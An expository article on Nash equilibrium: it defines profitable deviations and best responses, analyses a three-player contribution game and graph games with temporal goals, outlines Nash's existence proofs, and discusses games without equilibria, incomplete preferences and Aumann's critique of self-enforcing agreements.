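# Nash equilibrium and profitable deviations: the definition and how equilibrium is checked

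## Games, strategies and preferences

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result for each of several decision-makers depends on what all of them do. Economists apply it to competing firms, biologists to species that adapt to one another, and computer scientists to programs and protocols whose parts serve different owners. Its best-known concept is the Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own. A change of this kind that would bring a gain is a profitable deviation. The idea goes back at least to 1838, when the French mathematician Antoine-Augustin Cournot described firms choosing how much to produce, and the American mathematician John Nash defined it in general terms in two papers of 1950 and 1951. Checking for a profitable deviation means comparing what a player gets with what that player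 would have got by acting otherwise. This requires a model that specifies who the players are, what each of them can do, and how each ranks the results.

### Games as tables of payoffs

In *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (1950), Nash describes a game with n players, each with a finite set of pure strategies. Every combination of pure strategies, one from each player, gives each player a definite payment. In the simplest games a pure strategy is just an action, such as "confess" or "deny". A strategy profile, or profile for short, is a list with one strategy for every player. Player i's payoff function, uᵢ, assigns that player a number for each profile.

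Payoffs represent preferences. Osborne (2005), in *Strategic and extensive games*, starts from each player's ranking of the profiles and then introduces payoffs as a convenient way to write the ranking down. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two suspects each choose whether to stay quiet or inform on the other. For each suspect, the outcomes from best to worst are informing while the other stays quiet, both staying quiet, both informing, and staying quiet while the other informs. Osborne writes this as 3, 2, 1, 0, but 100, 7, 5, −2 would represent the same ranking. Players rank whole profiles, not just their own actions, so they can care about what happens to others. Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Games in Normal Form* (2008), stress that a "self-interested" player in this theory need not be selfish, because the payoffs already include any value the player places on a colleague's success.

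If s = (s₁, …, sₙ) is a strategy profile, s₋ᵢ is the list of strategies of every player except i. In the profile (tᵢ, s₋ᵢ), player i plays tᵢ and everyone else plays as in s.

In an example game, three players can each contribute to a common good at a cost of 1. If at least two contribute, all three receive 3, whether or not they contributed. A player who contributes alone receives nothing and loses 1.

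| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Payoffs to players 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| contributes | contributes | contributes | 2, 2, 2 |
| contributes | contributes | abstains | 2, 2, 3 |
| contributes | abstains | contributes | 2, 3, 2 |
| abstains | contributes | contributes | 3, 2, 2 |
| contributes | abstains | abstains | −1, 0, 0 |
| abstains | contributes | abstains | 0, −1, 0 |
| abstains | abstains | contributes | 0, 0, −1 |
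| abstains | abstains | abstains | 0, 0, 0 |

This is a small case of a game that the political economists Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal introduced in 1984. Nöldeke and Peña (2020) study it for groups of any size in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*. They set the benefit to 1 and the cost to c, which is between 0 and 1. Dividing every number in the table by three gives their game with three players, a threshold of two and c = 1/3. A player's contribution changes whether the good is provided only when exactly one of the other two contributes, and Nöldeke and Peña call such a player pivotal.

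Players may also randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies, and its support is the set of pure strategies to which it gives positive probability. A pure strategy is the special case whose support has one member. Player i's payoff from a mixed profile is i's expected payoff, which is the sum, over all combinations a of pure strategies, of i's payoff from a multiplied by the probability that the players, randomising independently, play a.

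uᵢ(s) = Σₐ uᵢ(a) · s₁(a₁) · s₂(a₂) · … · sₙ(aₙ)

Suppose all three players toss a fair coin to decide whether to contribute. Each row of the table then has probability 1/8, and player 1's expected payoff is (2 + 2 + 2 + 3 − 1)/8 = 1. If the other two keep tossing coins, player 1 expects 5/4 by contributing for certain and 3/4 by abstaining for certain. The coin toss gives the average of these two payoffs. More generally, as Nash (1951) put it in *Non-Cooperative Games*, payoffs are linear in each player's mixed strategy, so a mixture can never give a player more than the best pure strategy in its support.

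When outcomes depend on chance, a player's ranking of the outcomes is not enough to determine their choices, because the relative sizes of the gaps between payoffs also matter. Replacing payoffs of 3, 2, 1, 0 with 100, 7, 5, −2 keeps the ranking but may change which gamble the player prefers. Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by the same positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the player's preferences, so the payoffs in the contribution game can be divided by three without affecting the analysis.

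### Games that last

A table does not represent time. Osborne points out that an action can be a complete plan, with a response to every circumstance, so a table can describe events that unfold over time if each player chooses a plan once and for all. But a server that answers requests for years has infinitely many possible plans, so no one can write out the table, and computer scientists draw a graph instead.

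*Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2025) compares a game graph to snakes and ladders with a single token that all the players move. The graph has finitely many vertices joined by arrows, and each vertex belongs to one player. When the token is on a player's vertex, that player chooses an outgoing arrow for it to follow. Every vertex has at least one such arrow, possibly a loop back to itself, so the game never stops. No real system runs for ever, but an endless game avoids having to set an upper limit on the number of requests a system will serve, which is hard to do.

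A history is a finite path through the graph, and a play is an infinite path. A strategy for player i is a function that takes any history ending at one of player i's vertices and returns the next vertex, so the choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. A profile consists of one strategy for every player. Without randomisation, it determines exactly one play from the starting vertex, called its outcome. Each play gives every player a payoff.

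*Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games* (Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard, 2023) uses an example with three vertices, a, b and c. Player 1 owns a and c, and player 2 owns b. Play starts at a. From a, player 1 can stay or go to b. From b, player 2 can stay or go to c. The only arrow from c is a loop back to c, so player 1 has no choice there.

a (player 1, loop) → b (player 2, loop) → c (player 1, loop)

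Both players get a payoff of 1 if the token stays at b for ever, and 0 if it stays at a or c for ever. These are the only possible long-run outcomes, since the token never moves backwards.

Even this game has infinitely many strategies. Player 1 can leave a at once, after any number of rounds, or never. Player 2's choice at b can depend on how long player 1 waited. For example, player 2 can stay if the token spent an odd number of rounds at a, and leave for c otherwise. Player 2 must have a rule for b even if player 1 never moves the token there.

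In the graph games so far, only one player decides at a time. In a concurrent game, all the players choose actions simultaneously, and the combination determines the next state. The formal model in *The Complexity of Pure Strategy Relevant Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2025) lists each player's actions in each state and has a function that maps a state and one action per player to the next state. A turn-based game is then one where at most one player has more than one action in each state. Bouyer and colleagues, in *Pure Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Deterministic Games* (2015), prefer the concurrent form because simultaneous moves are natural in distributed systems. However, players in a concurrent game may be unable to tell who made which move, whereas the token's path on a turn-based graph always shows this. For example, if the contribution game were one round of a longer game and the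 players saw only whether the good had been provided, they could not tell from a failure who had abstained.

A strategy that depends on the whole history can require unlimited memory, which no computer has, so strategies are usually restricted to those that a finite machine can carry out, called finite-memory strategies. Brice and colleagues use a Mealy machine, which has finitely many internal states and begins in a fixed one. At each step it reads the current vertex, updates its state, and outputs the next vertex if the current one belongs to its player. Player 2's odd-or-even rule needs two states, one for each parity of the number of rounds at a. A machine with a single state can only react to the current vertex, and its strategy is called memoryless. Player 2 has two memoryless strategies, always stay at b and always leave.

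For concurrent games, *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020) uses a slightly different machine, called a Moore machine. Its internal state alone determines the player's action, and it then updates that state after reading everyone's actions. A simple example from *Multi-Player Games with LDL Goals over Finite Traces* (2020) sets a variable to true on odd rounds. Either kind of machine is a reasonable model of a program, and its finite description also lets an algorithm take a strategy as input.

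### What players want from a play

The graph determines only which plays are possible. Each player's preferences come from a goal, and commonly used goals differ in which features of an infinite play they depend on. Many are win-or-lose, with payoff 1 for a play that meets the goal and 0 otherwise.

A reachability goal requires the play to visit a target vertex at least once, as when a robot has to get to a warehouse. The complementary goal, safety, requires the play never to leave a permitted set, as when a dam should never flood. A Büchi goal, named after the Swiss logician Julius Richard Büchi, requires the play to visit a target set infinitely often, as when a delivery robot must keep returning to an apartment block. Its complement, co-Büchi, requires the play to stay inside a given set from some point on.

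Parity goals add priorities. Every vertex gets a whole number, its colour, and the player wins if the lowest colour that occurs infinitely often is even. In Brice's example, a robot delivers parcels to a castle and an apartment block, and the castle takes precedence. Colour 1 marks the arrival of a castle parcel and 0 its delivery, 3 the arrival of an apartment parcel and 2 its delivery, and 4 everything else. If castle parcels keep arriving, the robot wins only if it delivers to the castle infinitely often. If they stop, the same condition applies to the apartment block. Some papers, including *Lasso Games* (2026), use the highest colour instead, which changes only the numbering.

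Formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL) describe how a play unfolds, using operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The goal F p in *Nash Equilibrium and Bisimulation Invariance* (2018) means that p eventually holds, and G(request → F answer) means that every request eventually gets an answer.

With a mean-payoff goal, a player collects a reward at every step and cares about the long-run average. Brice's example is a solar plant that makes hydrogen, where a night without sun or a week of cleaning does no harm if the average stays high. If rₖ is the reward at step k, the payoff is the limit of (r₁ + … + rₙ)/n as n grows, or the lower limit if the averages don't converge. The a-b-c game is a mean-payoff game with reward 1 to both players for each loop at b and 0 for every other move. Spending a million rounds at a before moving to b does not change the payoff. Since the token visits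 b infinitely often exactly when it stays there, one can also treat the game as a Büchi game in which both players have b as their target.

Brice and colleagues also study other numerical goals. In quantitative reachability, reaching the target after n steps gives a payoff of 1/(1 + n), so players prefer to arrive early. In a discounted-sum game, later rewards shrink by a fixed factor per step. In an energy game, the running total of rewards must never drop below zero.

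### Zero-sum games and winning strategies

In a two-player zero-sum game, the payoffs add up to zero, so one player's gain is the other's loss. When the only outcomes are winning and losing, exactly one player wins. A winning strategy wins against everything the opponent might do. Engineers use such games to obtain guarantees. Brice, for example, treats the operator of a dam as one player and the weather and the electricity grid together as the opponent. When the water is high, the operator's winning strategy is to release some. A strategy that wins against a hostile opponent is safe in any weather, even though real weather is not deliberately hostile.

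In a zero-sum game with simultaneous moves, sometimes neither player has a pure winning strategy. In Matching Pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ, so any fixed choice loses to some reply. By contrast, *Games on Graphs* (2024) proves that in a turn-based reachability game on a finite graph, from each starting vertex, one of the two players has a winning strategy.

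A simple procedure finds the split by starting with the target and adding vertices to the set. At each step, it adds every vertex where the player who seeks the target has an arrow into the current set, and every vertex where all of the opponent's arrows lead into it. It stops when nothing changes. Suppose player 2 tries to reach c in the a-b-c graph and player 1 tries to prevent it. The set starts as {c}. The procedure adds b because player 2 can move from b to c, but it doesn't add a because player 1 can loop there forever. So player 2 wins from b and c, and player 1 wins from a.

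Zero-sum games also help analyze games that are not zero-sum. Merging all but one of the players into a single opponent, whose only aim is to keep the remaining player's payoff low, gives a zero-sum game. Brice defines the value of the starting vertex for that player as how much the player can still secure in this game. A theorem that the logician Donald Martin proved in 1975 ensures that, for all the goals above, the value does not depend on which side commits to a strategy first. With the original payoffs of the a-b-c game, the value of b for player 2 is 1, because player 2 can stay there. The value of a for player 1 is 0, because whenever player 1 goes to b, a hostile player 2 can move on to c.

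In a two-player zero-sum game with a reachability, safety, Büchi, co-Büchi or parity goal, a player who can win can do so with a memoryless strategy (*Window Parity Games*, 2016). A finite graph has only finitely many memoryless strategies, which considerably affects how hard these games are to solve.

### Measures of difficulty

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no questions into classes by how the effort of answering them grows with the size of the input. A question is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other question in it.

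- P holds the questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, such as who wins a reachability game, where the time grows in proportion to the number of vertices and arrows.
- NP holds those where every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
- coNP holds those where every "no" has such a proof. The question of who wins a two-player parity game lies in both NP and coNP, because a memoryless winning strategy for either player serves as the proof. *Window Parity Games* described the search for a polynomial-time algorithm as a long-standing open question, and *Lasso Games*, ten years later, still gives only membership in the two classes.
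- PSPACE holds the questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes; deciding whether a player can force visits to several different target sets in one play is complete for it.
- 2EXPTIME allows time that is doubly exponential, of the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is already more than four billion steps at n = 5.

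## Equilibrium as the absence of a profitable deviation

A strategy profile s is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every strategy tᵢ that player i could choose,

uᵢ(s) ≥ uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ).

The left side is player i's payoff from the profile s, and the right side is what i would get by playing tᵢ while everyone else plays as in s. A deviation tᵢ is profitable if uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) > uᵢ(s). A profile therefore fails to be an equilibrium exactly when at least one player has a profitable deviation, so confirming an equilibrium means checking every deviation of every player and finding none that is profitable.

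The traveler's dilemma, an example in Osborne and Rubinstein's *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (2023), involves both tasks. An airline loses two identical suitcases and asks each owner to name a whole number of dollars from 180 to 300. Both receive the lower of the two numbers, and if the numbers differ, the airline takes 5 dollars from the traveler who named the higher one and gives it to the other. If both name 180, neither can go lower, and going higher reduces a traveler's payment from 180 to 175, so this is an equilibrium. None of the other 14,640 pairs is an equilibrium. If the numbers differ, the traveler with the higher number gains 5 dollars by matching the lower one. If both name the same number above 180, either traveler gains 4 dollars by naming one dollar less.

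Of about 21,000 game theory students who answered this question online, 22 per cent chose 180 and 43 per cent chose 300. Osborne and Rubinstein suggest that many of them cared about more than how many dollars they got. Someone who dislikes gaining a few dollars at another's expense may prefer both naming 300 to undercutting the other traveller by a dollar. If both travellers feel this way, it is an equilibrium for both to name 300. Whether a deviation is profitable depends on the preferences in the model, so a modeller who gets those wrong may also get the equilibria wrong.

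### Best responses

A best response to s₋ᵢ is a strategy that gives player i at least as high a payoff as any of player i's other strategies when the other players play s₋ᵢ. Player i has no profitable deviation from s exactly when sᵢ is a best response to s₋ᵢ. A profile is therefore a Nash equilibrium if and only if every player's strategy is a best response to the other players' strategies.

This restatement helps in finding equilibria, because one can often write each player's best response as a formula and solve the formulas together. In another of Osborne and Rubinstein's examples, two partners in a project choose effort levels a₁ and a₂, each any number from zero up. Partner i's payoff is aᵢ(c + aⱼ) − aᵢ², where aⱼ is the other partner's effort and c is a positive constant. For a given aⱼ, this payoff is a parabola in aᵢ that peaks at (c + aⱼ)/2, so partner i's best response is (c +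 aⱼ)/2. The equations a₁ = (c + a₂)/2 and a₂ = (c + a₁)/2 have one solution, a₁ = a₂ = c, which gives each partner c². This satisfies the definition of equilibrium, because a partner who changes effort from c to c + d while the other stays at c gets c² − d², which is less than c² for every d other than zero.

Osborne (2004), in *Nash Equilibrium*, divides the concept into two assumptions: players choose what is best given their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct. The students' answers to the traveler's dilemma show how much the best choice depends on beliefs. Against the numbers the students chose, the best number to name was 298, and 180 is a best response only if the opponent is expected to name a very low number.

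### Why a tie is not a gain

The definition uses ≥, so a player in equilibrium may have another strategy that does equally well. An equilibrium is strict if every deviation leaves the deviator worse off, that is, if uᵢ(s) > uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for every player i and every tᵢ other than sᵢ. Otherwise it is weak.

Weak equilibria can be fragile. In a game in Nash's 1951 paper, player 1 chooses a or b and player 2 chooses α or β. Both get 1 if they play a and α, and both get 0 otherwise. The profile (a, α) is a strict equilibrium. But (b, β) is also an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone still gets 0. Nash listed it as an example of instability. Neither player loses by switching, and both gain if both switch.

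Counting a tie as a reason to deviate would exclude such cases, but it would exclude too much else. In Matching Pennies, every strategy is a best response to a fair coin, so the game would have no equilibrium even in mixed strategies. The problem is worse in game graphs, where a strategy must cover every history, because changing it only at a history that never occurs leaves the play unchanged. In the a-b-c graph of the previous section, suppose player 1 moves to b at once and player 2 stays there for ever, which gives both their best payoff. Player 1 can change the plan for the case in which the token is still at a after one round. That case never arises, so the payoff is the same and even this profile is not strict.

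*A choice-based axiomatization of Nash equilibrium* (Crescenzi, 2025) provides another, more principled argument for the ordinary definition. It considers all rules that assign each game a possibly empty set of profiles as its solutions, and imposes four conditions on these rules.

- If every player has a strategy that is at least as good as all their others whatever the rest do, the profile of these strategies is a solution.
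- Deleting strictly dominated strategies does not change the solutions. A strategy is strictly dominated if another strategy of the same player is better against everything the others might do.
- A solution remains a solution when one deletes strategies that are not part of it.
- If a profile is a solution of two games, it is also a solution of the game that merges them by pooling each player's strategies.

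Crescenzi proves that Nash equilibrium is the only rule that meets all four. Part of the proof shows why a profitable deviation disqualifies a profile. Suppose a rule accepts s although player j has a profitable deviation tⱼ. By the condition on deleting unused strategies, s is still a solution if we keep only sⱼ and tⱼ for player j and the strategies in s for everyone else. In this smaller game, tⱼ is better for j than sⱼ against the only strategies the others have, so sⱼ is strictly dominated and deleting it should leave the solutions unchanged. But deleting sⱼ also removes s, which is a contradiction. The conditions on dominant strategies and on merging then imply that the rule accepts every profile that has no profitable deviation.

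A rule that accepted only strict equilibria would break the condition on dominant strategies. If a single player is indifferent between two options, each is at least as good as the other, so both should be solutions, but neither is a strict equilibrium. Someone who thinks the weak equilibrium (b, β) is absurd can still reject it, but by the theorem they must then give up one of the conditions.

### The contribution game

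In the contribution game of the previous section, three players each decide whether to pay 1 towards a good that gives everyone 3 if at least two pay. There are eight pure profiles, and each player has one pure deviation from each profile. Since the players are interchangeable, only the number of contributors matters.

| Contributors | A contributor who stops | An abstainer who starts | Equilibrium? |
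|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | goes from 2 to 3 | (none) | no |
| 2 | goes from 2 to 0 | goes from 3 to 2 | yes |
| 1 | goes from −1 to 0 | goes from 0 to 2 | no |
| 0 | (none) | goes from 0 to −1 | yes |

With three contributors, anyone can stop paying and still enjoy the good. With two, the good is lost if either contributor stops paying, and the third player would gain nothing by contributing. With none, anyone who started contributing would pay 1 and get nothing back. The game therefore has four pure equilibria, all strict. In three of them a different pair contributes, with payoffs 2, 2 and 3, and in the fourth nobody contributes and everyone gets 0.

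Nash noted in 1950 that any two equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give each player the same expected payoff, and that this need not hold in general. It does not hold here. Combining strategies from different equilibria also need not produce an equilibrium. Suppose player 1 abstains, as in the equilibrium where players 2 and 3 contribute, and player 3 abstains, as in the equilibrium where players 1 and 2 contribute. Player 2 then contributes alone, which is not an equilibrium. Equilibrium is a property of a whole profile, so calling one player's strategy an "equilibrium strategy" makes sense only in relation to the others' strategies.

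Players who randomise have infinitely many possible deviations, but Nash needed to check only the pure ones, because a mixed strategy never has a higher expected payoff than the best pure strategy in it. In equilibrium, a player gives positive probability only to pure strategies that are best responses to the other players' strategies. Any pure strategies a player mixes must therefore have the same expected payoff, so every equilibrium in which someone mixes two or more is weak.

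These facts make the mixed equilibria easy to find. Contributing costs 1 and adds 3 to a player's payoff only when that player is pivotal, so a player is indifferent when the chance of being pivotal is 1/3. Suppose all three contribute with the same probability p. A player is pivotal when exactly one of the other two contributes, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Indifference requires 3 · 2p(1 − p) = 1, or

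6p(1 − p) = 1, so p = (1 ± √(1/3))/2,

which is about 0.211 or 0.789. In the equilibrium with the lower probability, the players provide the good about 12 per cent of the time and each expects 0.13. In the other they provide it about 88 per cent of the time and each expects 1.87. Nobody contributing, or p = 0, is the third symmetric equilibrium. The profile with p = 1 is not one, as the table shows.

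The game also has asymmetric mixed equilibria. Suppose player 3 contributes for certain and players 1 and 2 each contribute with probability 2/3. Player 1 is pivotal when player 2 abstains, which has probability 1/3, so player 1 is indifferent, and so is player 2 by the same reasoning. Player 3 is pivotal with probability 2 · (2/3) · (1/3) = 4/9, which is more than 1/3, and so prefers to contribute. Any of the three players can take player 3's role, so there are three more equilibria.

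The contribution game has no other equilibria, so there are nine in all. If only one player randomises, that player is pivotal with probability 0 or 1, never the 1/3 that randomising requires. If one player abstains for certain and the other two randomise, each must contribute with probability 1/3, so the abstainer is pivotal with probability 4/9 and would gain by contributing. If all three randomise, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, setting the pivotal chances of players 2 and 3 equal gives (p₂ − p₃)(1 − 2p₁) = 0. But p₁ = 1/2 would make player 2 pivotal with probability 1/2, so p₂ = p₃, and by the same argument all three are equal.

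Nash used similar reasoning on a three-player poker game with one-card hands, either high or low, and a single size of bet. Dominance removes some of the possible moves. Nash ruled out others by assuming that an equilibrium used them and deriving a contradiction. This left a system of equations with exactly one solution in the permitted range. In that solution, the first player opens the betting on a high card only about 31 per cent of the time. The expected payoffs for the first, second and third players are −0.147, −0.096 and 0.243, so the last player has the advantage.

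### Why every finite game has an equilibrium

The contribution game has many equilibria, and Nash proved that every finite game has at least one if players may use mixed strategies. In his half-page 1950 proof, one profile "counters" another if each player's strategy in it is a best response to the others' strategies in the other profile. An equilibrium is a profile that counters itself. The set of profiles that counter a given profile is convex, meaning that it contains every average of its members. Shizuo Kakutani's 1941 fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some profile counters itself.

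The 1951 proof needs only an older theorem by the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer and uses the gains from deviating directly. For each player i and each pure strategy α of that player, Nash defined

φᵢα(s) = max(0, pᵢα(s) − pᵢ(s)),

where pᵢ(s) is player i's payoff from s and pᵢα(s) is what i would get by switching to α while the others keep their strategies. So φᵢα(s) is the gain from that deviation, or zero if there is none. By the criterion about pure deviations, s is an equilibrium exactly when all these numbers are zero.

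Next, Nash defined a rule that shifts each player towards the strategies that would bring a gain. If player i currently plays α with probability cᵢα, the new probability is

c′ᵢα = (cᵢα + φᵢα(s)) / (1 + Φᵢ(s)),

where Φᵢ(s) is the sum of player i's gains over all of i's pure strategies. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. When all three players in the contribution game toss fair coins, contributing for certain would bring a player 5/4 instead of 1, a gain of 1/4, and abstaining for certain would bring no gain. The new probability of contributing is (1/2 + 1/4)/(1 + 1/4) = 0.6. If all three contribute for certain, each gains 1 by abstaining, and the rule moves the probability of contributing from 1 to 1/2.

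At an equilibrium all gains are zero, so the rule leaves the profile unchanged. The proof also needs the converse, that any profile s the rule leaves unchanged is an equilibrium. In such a profile, player i uses at least one pure strategy α that gives i a payoff no higher than i's average, because an average cannot be lower than every value it averages. The gain from α is zero, so the rule only divides α's probability by 1 + Φᵢ(s). Since that probability is positive and does not change, Φᵢ(s) must be zero. The same holds for every player, so nobody has a profitable deviation.

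The last step is to show that the rule leaves some profile unchanged. The rule is continuous because small changes in the probabilities produce small changes in the payoffs and gains, and so in the new probabilities. The set of all mixed profiles is closed, bounded and convex. For three players with two pure strategies each, it is a solid cube, and each dimension is one player's probability of contributing. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a continuous map from such a set to itself leaves at least one point unchanged. In one dimension, this is because a continuous curve from the left side of a square to the right side must meet the diagonal, where the output equals the input.

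The symmetric profiles of the contribution game provide such a square. If everyone contributes with probability p, the rule gives all three players the same new probability. Plotted against p, the curve of new probabilities meets the diagonal at 0, 0.211 and 0.789, which are the three symmetric equilibria. Nash proved more generally that every finite game has an equilibrium that respects all the game's symmetries. The proof does not provide a method for finding an equilibrium, because Brouwer's theorem does not specify where the unchanged point lies.

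### Games without an equilibrium

Nash's theorem requires that players can use mixed strategies and have finitely many pure ones. Without randomisation, Matching Pennies has no equilibrium. The winner gets 1 and the loser −1, so in each of the four pure profiles the loser gains 2 by turning the coin over. Osborne and Rubinstein find this unsurprising, since people play such games in order to make random choices. The only equilibrium is for both players to toss fair coins. If the player who wants a match showed heads more often than tails, the other would always show tails, and then the first player would do better by showing tails too.

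With infinitely many strategies, a profitable deviation may exist from every profile because no deviation is the best. In Osborne and Rubinstein's location game, sellers choose points on a street, represented by the numbers from 0 to 1, where customers live evenly spread and go to the nearest seller. With two sellers, the only equilibrium is for both to stand in the middle, but with three there is no equilibrium in pure strategies. If all three stand at the same point, each gets a third of the customers, and one of them can get more by stepping slightly to one side. In any other arrangement, some seller stands alone with both rivals on the same side. This seller gains by moving closer to them, and however close the seller moves, an even closer point would be better.

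Bruyère and Raskin (2025), in *Games with ω-Automatic Preference Relations*, give a one-player game in which every strategy has a profitable deviation. The player moves on a graph with two vertices. From v₀ the player can loop back to v₀ or go to v₁, and from v₁ the only move is to loop. The player wants to reach v₁ as late as possible, but never reaching it is the worst outcome. If the player's strategy is to loop at v₀ forever, going to v₁ at some point is a profitable deviation. If the strategy is to loop k times and then go to v₁, looping k + 1 times first is better.

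Randomising would not help. Suppose the payoff for reaching v₁ after k loops is (k + 1)/(k + 2), and 0 for never reaching it, which preserves the player's ranking. Any mixture of delays has an expected payoff below 1, so a long enough fixed delay gives a higher payoff.

Bruyère and Raskin trace the problem to an infinite chain of better and better plays with no best one. They prove that a game graph always has an equilibrium in finite-memory strategies when finite automata can describe the players' preferences and each player sorts the plays into finitely many classes of equally good ones. Reachability, safety, Büchi and parity goals meet these conditions, since they divide plays into two classes, won and lost. Having finitely many classes is not necessary, however. If the player at v₀ wanted to reach v₁ as early as possible, there would still be infinitely many classes, one for each delay,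 but going at once would be an equilibrium.

Cyclic preferences can also rule out equilibrium. If a single player choosing among x, y and z prefers y to x, z to y and x to z, there is always a better option than the one chosen. *Acyclicity of Preferences, Nash Equilibria, and Subgame Perfect Equilibria* (2007) proves that if all games with a given family of preferences have Nash equilibria, then those preferences contain no cycle.

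### When players cannot rank every pair of outcomes

A player with numerical payoffs can compare any two outcomes, but some preferences leave pairs of outcomes unranked. *Nash Equilibria with Incomplete Preferences* (Cerboni Baiardi, Caprari and Molho, 2025) models two competing firms, each with owners who want profit and managers who want revenue. If a firm prefers one outcome to another only when the first is at least as good on both counts and better on one, it cannot rank an outcome with more profit and less revenue against one with less profit and more revenue, so its preferences are incomplete.

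The notation x ≽ᵢ y means that player i finds x at least as good as y. *Nash Equilibrium in Games on Graphs with Incomplete Preferences* (Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu, 2024) distinguishes two relations that a tie in payoffs would not. Player i is indifferent between x and y if both x ≽ᵢ y and y ≽ᵢ x hold, and x and y are incomparable for player i if neither holds. Player i strictly prefers x to y, written x ≻ᵢ y, if x ≽ᵢ y holds and y ≽ᵢ x does not.

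There are now two ways to carry over the definition of equilibrium:

- No strictly preferred alternative: for no player i and no strategy tᵢ does (tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≻ᵢ s hold.
- At least as good as every alternative: for every player i and every strategy tᵢ, s ≽ᵢ (tᵢ, s₋ᵢ).

If a player with complete preferences strictly prefers no alternative, the original strategy must be at least as good as every alternative, so the two conditions are equivalent. With incomplete preferences, the second condition is stronger, because a single incomparable alternative violates it.

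Bruyère and Raskin use a simple graph to compare two requirements for equilibrium: that no alternative be strictly preferred, and the stronger requirement that each player's strategy be at least as good as every alternative. One player makes a single choice, between going to v₁ for ever and going to v₂ for ever, and cannot compare the two. Both choices are equilibria under the weaker requirement because neither has a strictly preferred alternative. Under the stronger requirement the game has no equilibrium because neither choice is at least as good as the other. Bruyère and Raskin reject the stronger requirement for this reason. Kulkarni and colleagues and Cerboni Baiardi and colleagues also define equilibrium by the absence of a strictly preferred alternative, which matches the definition of a profitable deviation as one that the deviator strictly prefers. Under this definition, an equilibrium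 strategy need not be at least as good as every alternative, since the player may be unable to compare some of them.

A natural way to handle incomplete preferences is to complete them by ranking the incomparable pairs without reversing any strict preference. If s is an equilibrium under the completed preferences, it is also an equilibrium under the original ones, because any deviation a player strictly prefers under the original preferences is still strictly preferred after completion. Bruyère and Raskin use this step to extend their existence theorem to players with incomplete preferences. Bade (2005) showed in *Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences* that the set of equilibria of a game with incomplete preferences is the union of the equilibrium sets of certain games with complete preferences. Different completions give different equilibria, so incompleteness tends to enlarge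 the set.

Completing a firm's preferences over profit and revenue with a weighted sum can miss equilibria. Suppose a firm can choose among three plans with profit and revenue of (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 3). No plan is better than (1, 1) on both counts, so choosing it is an equilibrium. With weight w on profit and 1 − w on revenue, the plans score 3w, 1 and 3(1 − w). The first or third plan always scores at least 1.5, so no weight makes (1, 1) the best choice. Cerboni Baiardi and colleagues found an equilibrium of this kind in their model of two firms. They avoid the problem by completing the preferences relative to the profile being tested. A player's value function gives 0 to the profile itself and to any deviation the player finds equally good, 1 to any deviation the player strictly prefers, and −1 to everything else, including incomparable deviations. The profile is an equilibrium of the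 original game exactly when it is an equilibrium of the game with these values.

Backward induction, which solves a game by working from the last decision to the first, is reliable with payoffs but can also fail when preferences are incomplete. Suppose a player can take x now or move on and then choose between y and z. The player strictly prefers z to x but cannot compare y with either. At the last decision, y is acceptable because z is not better. At the first decision, the player compares x with y, and x is acceptable too. The result is x, although the player could have had z by choosing differently at both points, so the plan has a profitable deviation. *Acyclicity of Preferences, Nash Equilibria, and Subgame Perfect Equilibria* also demonstrates this failure for partially ordered preferences.

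## Why the other players are held fixed, and when groups deviate

The inequality that defines a Nash equilibrium compares a profile only with those that differ from it in one player's strategy. In the contribution game, each pure profile has seven alternatives. The check covers the three that one player can reach alone and leaves out the four that require two or three players to switch together.

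Game theorists have defended this restriction as a condition that agreements must meet if nobody enforces them, as a consequence of rational reasoning, and as a description of where repeated adjustment settles. *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict* (Frahm, 2016) reports that the philosopher Mathias Risse examined the arguments for Nash equilibrium and concluded that they fail or have limited scope.

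### Agreements that nobody enforces

Suppose the players agree before the game on a strategy for each player, then choose separately with no binding contract. Each player compares keeping the agreement with breaking it alone, expecting the others to keep it. The others' strategies are held fixed in this comparison because they choose without seeing the breach. If a player would be better off breaking the agreement, that player will break it, and the others, foreseeing this, have no reason to rely on it. So an agreement can hold only if it is a Nash equilibrium.

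The mathematician Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that players may not keep to an equilibrium even if they have agreed on it. He used the following game, in which player 1 chooses the row, player 2 chooses the column, and player 1's payoff comes first.

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: A | 7, 7 | 8, 0 |
| Player 1: B | 0, 8 | 9, 9 |

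Both (A, A) and (B, B) are equilibria, and both players prefer (B, B), but B is risky. If the other player chooses B with probability q, playing B gives 9q on average and playing A gives 8q + 7(1 − q) = 7 + q, so B is better only when q is above 7/8. Suppose the players agree on (B, B). A player who secretly means to play A will agree just as readily, because A gives 8 if the other plays B and only 7 if the other plays A. Aumann concluded that such an agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do" (quoted in Charness, 2000, *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*). The agreement should therefore not ease a player's doubts about the other.

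In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) distinguish two properties of a message about the speaker's intentions. The message is self-committing if a speaker who expects the listener to believe it has a reason to carry it out, and self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. "I will play B" is self-committing, because B is the best response to B, but it is not self-signalling. Farrell and Rabin accept the force of Aumann's argument but suspect that talk would help anyway. Farrell had argued in 1988 that Aumann's objection is compelling if a player decides what to do before deciding what to say, but much less clear if the message comes first.

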